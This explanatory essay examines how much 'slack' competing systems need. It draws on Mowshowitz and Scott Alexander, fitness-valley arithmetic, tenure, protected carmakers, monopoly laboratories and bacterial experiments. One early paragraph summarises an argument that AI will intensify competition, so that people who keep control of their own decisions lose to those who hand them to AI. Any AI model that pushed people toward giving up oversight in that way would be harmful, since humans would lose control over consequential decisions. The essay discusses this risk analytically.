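Some competitions may also be unfinished. Alexander imagined rats on an island giving up art because rats that spend all their time looking for food have more offspring. If the artists have 10% fewer offspring in each generation, two groups that start equal in size will differ by a factor of ten after 22 generations. If the artists have only 1% fewer, it takes about 230 generations, which for humans is nearly 6,000 years. *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025), a post on a history blog, warns against treating farming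 societies as a simulation that has run long enough to settle. Humans have existed for about 300,000 years, but farming is perhaps 20,000 years old and reached most places much later.

*Perfect Competition* adds that such a trap may never become stable. People with no surplus stop investing in children, infrastructure and social norms, until a new threat brings down the whole order and another replaces it. This restores some slack, but as another reader said, the shocks also kill a lot of people.

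Mowshowitz later made a related argument about AI in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. He writes that human institutions work badly but get by because there is "a ton of surplus that can be sacrificed". He expects AI to make competition much fiercer and to remove the need for human cooperation, so that people who keep control of their own decisions lose to those who hand them over to AI.

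### Inside an immoral maze

Mowshowitz thinks competition can be worse than perfect competition if people can't easily leave. He calls this super-perfect competition. One of his examples is ride-sharing, where companies paid heavily to enter the market because they hoped for profits later. Too many companies did this, so they competed at a loss.

He sees the same thing among middle managers in what he calls immoral mazes, large organisations with many layers of management where people get ahead more through office politics than through useful work. The name comes from *Moral Mazes*, the sociologist Robert Jackall's study of corporate managers. Suppose ten managers want the same promotion and each works 45 hours a week. Their boss can't easily tell who contributes most, so working longer counts as evidence. One of them starts working 50 hours, and the others follow. Each has given up five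 hours a week, but there is still only one promotion, and the company may be no better off. Leaving is hard, because the trust a manager has earned from colleagues helps little at another company.

A maze combines the bakeries' problem with Maya's. Its managers compete for something scarce by showing how much they will sacrifice. In *Moloch Hasn't Won*, Mowshowitz wrote that people almost never give up slack for efficiency, and that the real reason is to have others notice the sacrifice. He said he hadn't justified this yet, and two years later he still hadn't written the post that was meant to do so. The claim is plausible in offices where nobody can measure the work, but much less plausible in a market where a slightly lower price wins the sale.

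One reader thought Mowshowitz had the role of competition backwards. The reader argued that companies such as Google and Microsoft can survive office politics because patents and copyright protect them from rivals. Restaurants face intense competition and generally aren't mazes, since everyone knows what needs doing and people who do it badly lose their jobs. If so, weaker competition between companies would allow more office politics.

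A second reader, who had worked in two restaurants, remembered them differently. Some people kept their jobs long after they should have lost them, and in quiet periods workers didn't always know what to do next. This reader suspected that restaurants avoid becoming mazes because they are small and have few layers of management. The first reader replied that competition keeps them small.

Mowshowitz answered that he blamed competition between managers inside companies and had never proposed less competition between the companies themselves. That answers the charge, but a company's spare money can pay for longer breaks or for ten people trying to outdo each other, and outside competition threatens both. The restaurant example can't show how much competition helps, because restaurants differ from Google in size as well as in how many rivals they have. It would be better to compare large companies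 that have many rivals with equally large ones that have few. The second reader would bet that more competitive industries have fewer mazes, but nobody in the discussion had measured this.

### Pressure without rivals

Slack can disappear even where there is no competition. In a government call centre with no rivals, staff might take a minute's rest after each five-minute call, so each person handles ten calls an hour. If the government judges the centre only by how many calls it answers, the easiest way to improve is to abolish the rest, which raises the number to 12. To get beyond 12, staff have to hurry callers off the phone.

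Mowshowitz's general rule in *Moloch Hasn't Won* is that someone who optimises for one thing and is indifferent to another will, by default, work against the second if it uses any resources. The effect gets worse the harder they optimise. He allowed for exceptions when they deliberately optimise for the second thing too, or when it turns out to help with the first. In the second case, for example, a manager who counts solved problems will want to keep some of the staff's rest time if tired staff give wrong answers and people have to ring again.

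He went further and argued that every simple target anyone has suggested would destroy all value if pursued completely. This depends on the idea that human values are fragile, so that losing one essential part ruins the whole, and he accepted that a reader could reasonably reject it. The call centre example doesn't depend on this stronger claim, because the staff lose their rest long before anyone pursues the target completely.

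Another reader suggested that "too much optimisation" really means optimising for the wrong things. That seems right for the call centre, because solved problems are a better target than answered calls and aren't much harder to count. It is difficult to find a similar target for slack in general. Much of its benefit depends on emergencies that may not happen this year and ideas that nobody has had yet, so a manager looking at this month's figures will see only the cost.

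## How to judge how much slack a competing system should have

A manager who wants to protect her staff's slack still has to decide how much to allow. In *Studies On Slack*, a May 2020 essay on his blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander argued that a system can produce stronger competitors by making its members compete less, but that it fails if they don't compete at all.

Alexander credited Mowshowitz with the word but changed its meaning. In the 2017 post, Slack is the absence of binding constraints on a person, whereas in Alexander's essay it is mostly the absence of competition in an environment. The two often go together, but not always. The owner of a town's only bakery may have so much debt that she can't afford a day off, while a rich baker in a price war has plenty of Slack in the original sense.

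### Three parts of an eye

Alexander's main example is an imaginary planet of eyeless animals. To see, an animal needs three eye parts, which have to evolve in order through separate rare mutations. Having only one or two parts is useless, and each part increases the amount of food the animal needs by 1%. An animal with all three would easily outcompete the rest.

If the fittest animals always survive and the least fit always die, an animal with only the first of an eye's three parts dies, because it needs more food than its neighbours and gets nothing in return. It leaves no descendants who might acquire the second part, so eyes never evolve. If survival depends partly on luck, some of these animals do leave descendants, and one of them may eventually have all three parts. Luck matters more after a disaster, when the survivors have more food than they can eat, or on an island with only a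 few animals. But if survival is entirely a matter of luck, sighted animals do no better than blind ones, and eyes don't spread.

Biologists call the stretch between no eyes and complete eyes, where partial eyes are a disadvantage, a fitness valley. As Alexander acknowledged, scientists think real eyes did not have to cross one, because each step towards them was useful in itself. Valleys do exist elsewhere, though. *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations* (Ochs and Desai, 2015) reports that experiments have repeatedly found mutations that are useless or harmful separately but beneficial together. One of Alexander's readers, phi, objected that a real eye is far too complicated to evolve by chance, however much slack the animals have. That seems right, and it suggests slack helps much more with short valleys than with long ones.

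### How much luck does it take?

Alexander gave no probabilities, but a standard formula that Ochs and Desai use makes it possible to calculate some. Suppose that needing 1% more food means having 1% fewer offspring, and that the population stays at N animals. The chance that the descendants of one animal with the first eye part eventually replace all the others is

(e^0.02 − 1) / (e^(0.02N) − 1).

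This chance is about 9% in a population of 10, 0.3% in a population of 100, and effectively zero in a population of 10,000. A mutation that had no effect on offspring would have a chance of one divided by the population size, or 10%, 1% and 0.01%. The reduction in offspring therefore hardly matters among ten animals but is decisive among 10,000. Weaker competition has a similar effect to a smaller population. If food became so plentiful that the first part reduced offspring by only 0.1%, its chance among 100 animals would rise from 0.3% to 0.9%, close to the 1% it would have by luck alone.

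The same formula shows why some competition has to remain. Suppose sighted animals have 10% more offspring than blind ones. In a population of 10,000, the first sighted animal has an 18% chance of founding a line that takes over. If sight gave no advantage, the chance would be 0.01%.

Large populations also have another way across. The first part doesn't have to take over, because a few animals can carry it for a while, and one of their descendants may get the next part before the line dies out. Biologists call this stochastic tunnelling. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose an eye has only two parts and each appears in one birth in a million. An animal with the first part then has a chance of about

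2 × (mutation rate) × (benefit of the eye) / (cost of the first part) = 2 × 0.000001 × 0.1 / 0.01,

or one in 50,000, of founding a line that completes the eye and takes over. A population of 10,000 produces such an animal about once every 100 generations, so it takes about 100 × 50,000 = 5 million generations to evolve eyes. Combining the two routes gives these rough averages:

| Population | Generations until eyes evolve |
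|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 million |
| 100 | 3.2 million |
| 1,000 | 50 million |
| 10,000 | 5 million |
| 100,000 | 500,000 |

The population of 1,000 does worst because it is too large for a harmful part to take over by luck and too small to make many attempts. Ochs and Desai found a similar pattern when a population could either cross a valley or take a smaller, immediate improvement. Populations of intermediate size were the most likely to take the smaller improvement, even if it led to a dead end.

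This complicates Alexander's argument. He was right that a population can't cross a valley if every slightly weaker animal dies immediately. But a 1% disadvantage is much milder, and a large population can cross despite effective selection because it makes so many attempts. Similarly, an industry with thousands of start-ups may find a difficult invention even though nearly all of them fail and none has much slack.

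### Why nobody can relax alone

The eyeless animals would do better in the long run if they all competed less, but none of them can safely stop alone. The families bidding for houses near good schools have the same problem.

To illustrate the problem, Alexander imagines a planet where a solar flare kills every unshielded animal once in an eon. Growing a shield takes 1% more energy. If half the animals have shields just after a flare, and having one means 1% fewer offspring, only about one in 23,000 will still have a shield 1,000 generations later. The next flare then kills nearly all of them, because evolution favored unshielded animals between flares even though shields would have saved the whole species.

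Competition between groups sometimes restrains harmful competition within them. A cell in the human body could leave more copies of itself by dividing as fast as possible, as cancer cells do. But bodies also compete with each other, and those that control their cells leave more children. Over many generations, this competition has produced immune systems that kill cancer cells and genetic programs that make damaged cells destroy themselves.

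Alexander calls this a two-layer system, with bodies competing in the outer layer and cells in the inner one. It works because the cells share a set of rules, cells that break them are worse off, and bodies with better rules tend to win. Companies can work the same way if those that promote people for good work beat those run by office politics. The outer competition can also favour rules that give people slack, if slack makes the group stronger.

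His main example is academic research. A researcher can publish five fashionable papers this year or start a long project that may lead to a major discovery. If the university reviews jobs every year, one who chose the long project will have nothing to show at the first review and may be dismissed. No researcher can safely ignore the reviews, but the university can change them by offering tenure. If tenured staff do better research, the university becomes more famous and other universities have a reason to copy it.

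The mechanism is plausible, but the spread of tenure is weak evidence for it. Academics campaigned for tenure because they wanted job security, and universities may keep it because it attracts well-known professors who bring in grants. Old universities also survived for centuries without tenure, so competition between universities doesn't quickly eliminate those with the wrong rules. Alexander acknowledged some of this, saying that politics and resistance to change could stop universities from finding the best system.

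He may also have been too strict about when selection between groups can work. He said that when researchers destroyed insect populations that grew too large, hoping the insects would evolve to have fewer young, the insects became cannibals instead. In the original experiment, on flour beetles, some populations did become more cannibalistic, but others developed more slowly or had fewer young. This happened without any authority enforcing restraint. Small groups happened to differ, and the experimenters used the ones with fewer beetles to found new groups. That is hard to arrange outside a laboratory, so shared rules are still the more practical way to protect slack in a university or a company.

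### Protected carmakers and monopoly laboratories

Two of Alexander's seven cases show what he thought the right mixture of slack and competition might look like. After the Second World War, as he understood the history, Japanese carmakers could not compete with established American companies. Japan put high tariffs on foreign cars, which gave Toyota and Nissan time to develop their own methods. Toyota's methods turned out to be more efficient. The company began exporting to the United States, where buyers preferred its cars despite American tariffs, and American companies eventually copied its methods.

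On this account, both countries' policies mattered. Without Japan's tariffs, Toyota might have gone out of business while its cars were still worse than American ones. If American tariffs had kept Toyota out, American companies would have had little reason to learn from it. Alexander invited better-informed readers to correct his history, and even if it is right, one success doesn't show how often tariffs work. A protected company that will never improve also looks like Toyota did in its early years, so a government needs some way to decide when to end the protection.

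Alexander's other case is the large corporate laboratory. Xerox had a near-monopoly on photocopiers for decades, and its research centre, PARC, developed laser printing and Ethernet. Bell Labs, which belonged to the telephone monopoly AT&T, produced the transistor, information theory and the Unix operating system. Research costs money now and may not pay off for 20 years, which a company can accept more easily if no rival can take its customers in the meantime. But Xerox wasn't the first company to bring a personal computer to market, and it missed most of the computer revolution. Alexander suspected that a lack of competition had also made Xerox slow to change.

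The famous laboratories don't show that monopolies produce more inventions overall. A monopolist gets the credit for nearly everything its industry invents. Suppose it makes 30 useful inventions a year, and after the government breaks it up, six rivals make eight each. The monopolist looks almost four times as inventive as any of the rivals, but the industry now produces 48 inventions a year instead of 30. A fair comparison would count the whole industry's inventions and account for differences in their importance.

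### Does the best level lie in the middle?

An experiment with bacteria comes close to testing Alexander's evolutionary argument. Nahum (2013), in *Enhancing Evolution*, grew *E. coli* in plates of 96 wells. Every 12 hours, he moved a sample from each well into fresh food, and a robot added bacteria from another well to about a third of the wells. In the divided populations, the newcomers always came from a neighbouring well. In the mixed populations, they could come from anywhere on the plate. He ran five populations of each kind for 36 transfers, or 18 days.

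A successful mutant can spread quickly through a mixed population and eliminate its rivals before they can improve. In a divided population it spreads slowly, so bacteria in distant wells can go on evolving in other directions. In Nahum's experiment, published in PNAS in 2015, the mixed populations were fitter after 12 transfers, but by 36 transfers the divided ones had overtaken them and accumulated more mutations. Both fitness differences were statistically significant, though there were only five populations of each kind.

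The result supports the idea that less competition early on can lead to stronger competitors later. It can't show that an intermediate level of competition is best, because Nahum compared only two arrangements and neither was complete isolation. The bacteria probably didn't cross a fitness valley. In Nahum's explanation, they started with several ways to improve, and the divided populations could explore more of them before one took over. His computer simulations suggest that this helps only if some routes end at lower peaks than others. When every route led to the same peak, the divided populations just reached it later.

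Other experiments have had different results. Nahum discusses one with yeast in which more migration between groups led to higher fitness. *Accelerated evolution in networked metapopulations of Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (2026) compares four groups of bacteria connected in a star, with one group at the centre, to four groups that mixed fully. The star sped up adaptation when the groups were small, but made no difference when they were large.

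A middle level of migration has better theoretical support. Bitbol and Schwab (2014), in *Quantifying the Role of Population Subdivision in Evolution on Rugged Fitness Landscapes*, modelled a population split into equal groups that occasionally exchange members. The population crosses a fitness valley fastest when migration is rare enough for each group to make its own attempt, but common enough for the first successful group to spread the result. This works only if the groups are small enough for a harmful mutation to take over one of them by chance. The finding fits Alexander's suggestion that the best arrangement may be many partly isolated groups, or alternating periods of high and low competition, rather than the same moderate competition everywhere.

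Stronger selection can also be better. *Impact of population size on early adaptation in rugged fitness landscapes* (2023) used eight sets of measurements from real organisms to model how much fitness populations reach early in adaptation. Larger populations, where selection is more reliable, generally reached higher fitness. An intermediate size was notably better in only two of the eight cases.

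Research on companies uses "slack" differently, to mean resources beyond the minimum needed to produce a given output, such as spare staff or money. In *Is slack good or bad for innovation?*, Nohria and Gulati (1996) studied 264 departments of two multinational companies. They proposed that spare resources lead to more experiments but less discipline about which projects to continue. In their data, innovation was highest at intermediate levels of slack. In a second article on the same departments, Nohria and Gulati (1997) explained that too little slack discourages any experiment that might fail, while too much makes people complacent.

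This is the most direct evidence that a moderate amount of slack is best, but it comes from a survey of two companies. Departments with moderate resources may differ from the rest in other ways, and a department that stops innovating may end up with spare staff because it has fewer projects. Later studies of slack, risk-taking and innovation had inconsistent results. Some found that slack helped, some that it hurt, some that the relationship was curved, and others that slack had no direct effect.

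Even a reliable curve wouldn't tell a manager what to do unless she knew where its peak was. Suppose a department spends a share x of its time on experiments, and the fraction of them that leads to anything useful falls as (1 − x)^k, because people get less careful. The number of useful results is then proportional to

x(1 − x)^k,

which is highest at x = 1/(1 + k). If k is 1, the department should spend half its time on experiments. If k is 9, it should spend a tenth. Both curves are zero at either end and highest somewhere between, so knowing that both extremes are bad tells the manager very little about which department she has.

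### What people do with slack

When selection on the eyeless animals weakens, mutations spread by chance, and a useful combination may turn up whatever the animals are trying to do. People, however, choose how to use their slack, so more slack leads to important work only if they already want to do it. Phi imagined a selfish scientist who writes fashionable papers when his job is at risk and plays video games once he has tenure. With an intermediate amount of slack, he writes just enough papers to keep his job and plays video games the rest of the time. A selfish monopolist might likewise pay himself a bonus and buy a yacht instead of funding a laboratory.

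This is a serious objection to applying the evolutionary argument directly to people, but it doesn't rule out giving slack to a mixed group. Suppose a university gives tenure to ten researchers. Nine stop working, and the tenth makes a discovery worth 20 ordinary careers. The university comes out well ahead. If the discovery were worth only five careers, the university would have done better to keep annual reviews. It could improve its chances by giving tenure to people who did ambitious work before they had much freedom.

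*If You Cut Employees Some Slack, Will They Innovate?*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes a survey of 427 employees of North American companies. Different types of employees responded differently to programmes that gave them slack for innovation, and different kinds of slack suited different people. A company may therefore learn less by giving everyone the same free afternoon than by finding out who would rather have money for equipment.

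### Telling too much from too little

A problem can easily look like a lack of slack when something else is wrong. Alexander asks why nobody builds a rival factory if Boeing sells bad aircraft at high prices. He answers that a newcomer would lose money for years before selling its first plane, and few people have enough slack to wait. He adds that Boeing could cut its prices while the factory was half built.

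The price cut may deter investors more than the wait does. Suppose a factory costs 20 billion and would earn 5 billion a year at today's prices, but only 1 billion once Boeing cuts its prices. An investor who can get 5% elsewhere would earn the same 1 billion without building anything. She would stay out even if she could wait forever, so more slack wouldn't help. Boeing also has a large rival in Airbus, and an investor who thought Boeing was badly run could try to buy enough shares to change the management. If she failed, it might be because of the company's politics or the difficulty of making aircraft.

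Alexander's essay offers no measure of whether a particular system has too much or too little slack, so any result is easy to explain afterwards. If a protected company invents something, we can say it had the slack to experiment, and if it stagnates, we can say it had too much. The same facts about Xerox can support both conclusions. Alexander acknowledged that some of his examples, especially the historical ones, were speculative. His general answer was to let groups with different rules compete and see which did best. That works for cells, which have had a very long time, but a university has to decide how often to review its staff without waiting for hundreds of rivals to succeed or fail.

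How much slack is useful depends first on whether work must get worse before it gets better. If researchers can improve their work in small steps that each help, frequent reviews may do little harm, and extra slack may only slow them down, as dividing the population did in Nahum's simulations with a single peak. If a promising project would look worse than ordinary work for four years, an annual review will probably end it. The useful amount of slack then depends on how long the bad period lasts, how much it costs, and how many people are making the attempt.

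Research funders are well placed to test this. Some already choose grants by lottery, as Alexander mentions, so they could also use one to decide who gets money for one year and who gets it for five. They would have to set the comparison date in advance and make it late enough. If Nahum had stopped after 12 transfers, he would have concluded that the mixed populations were better.
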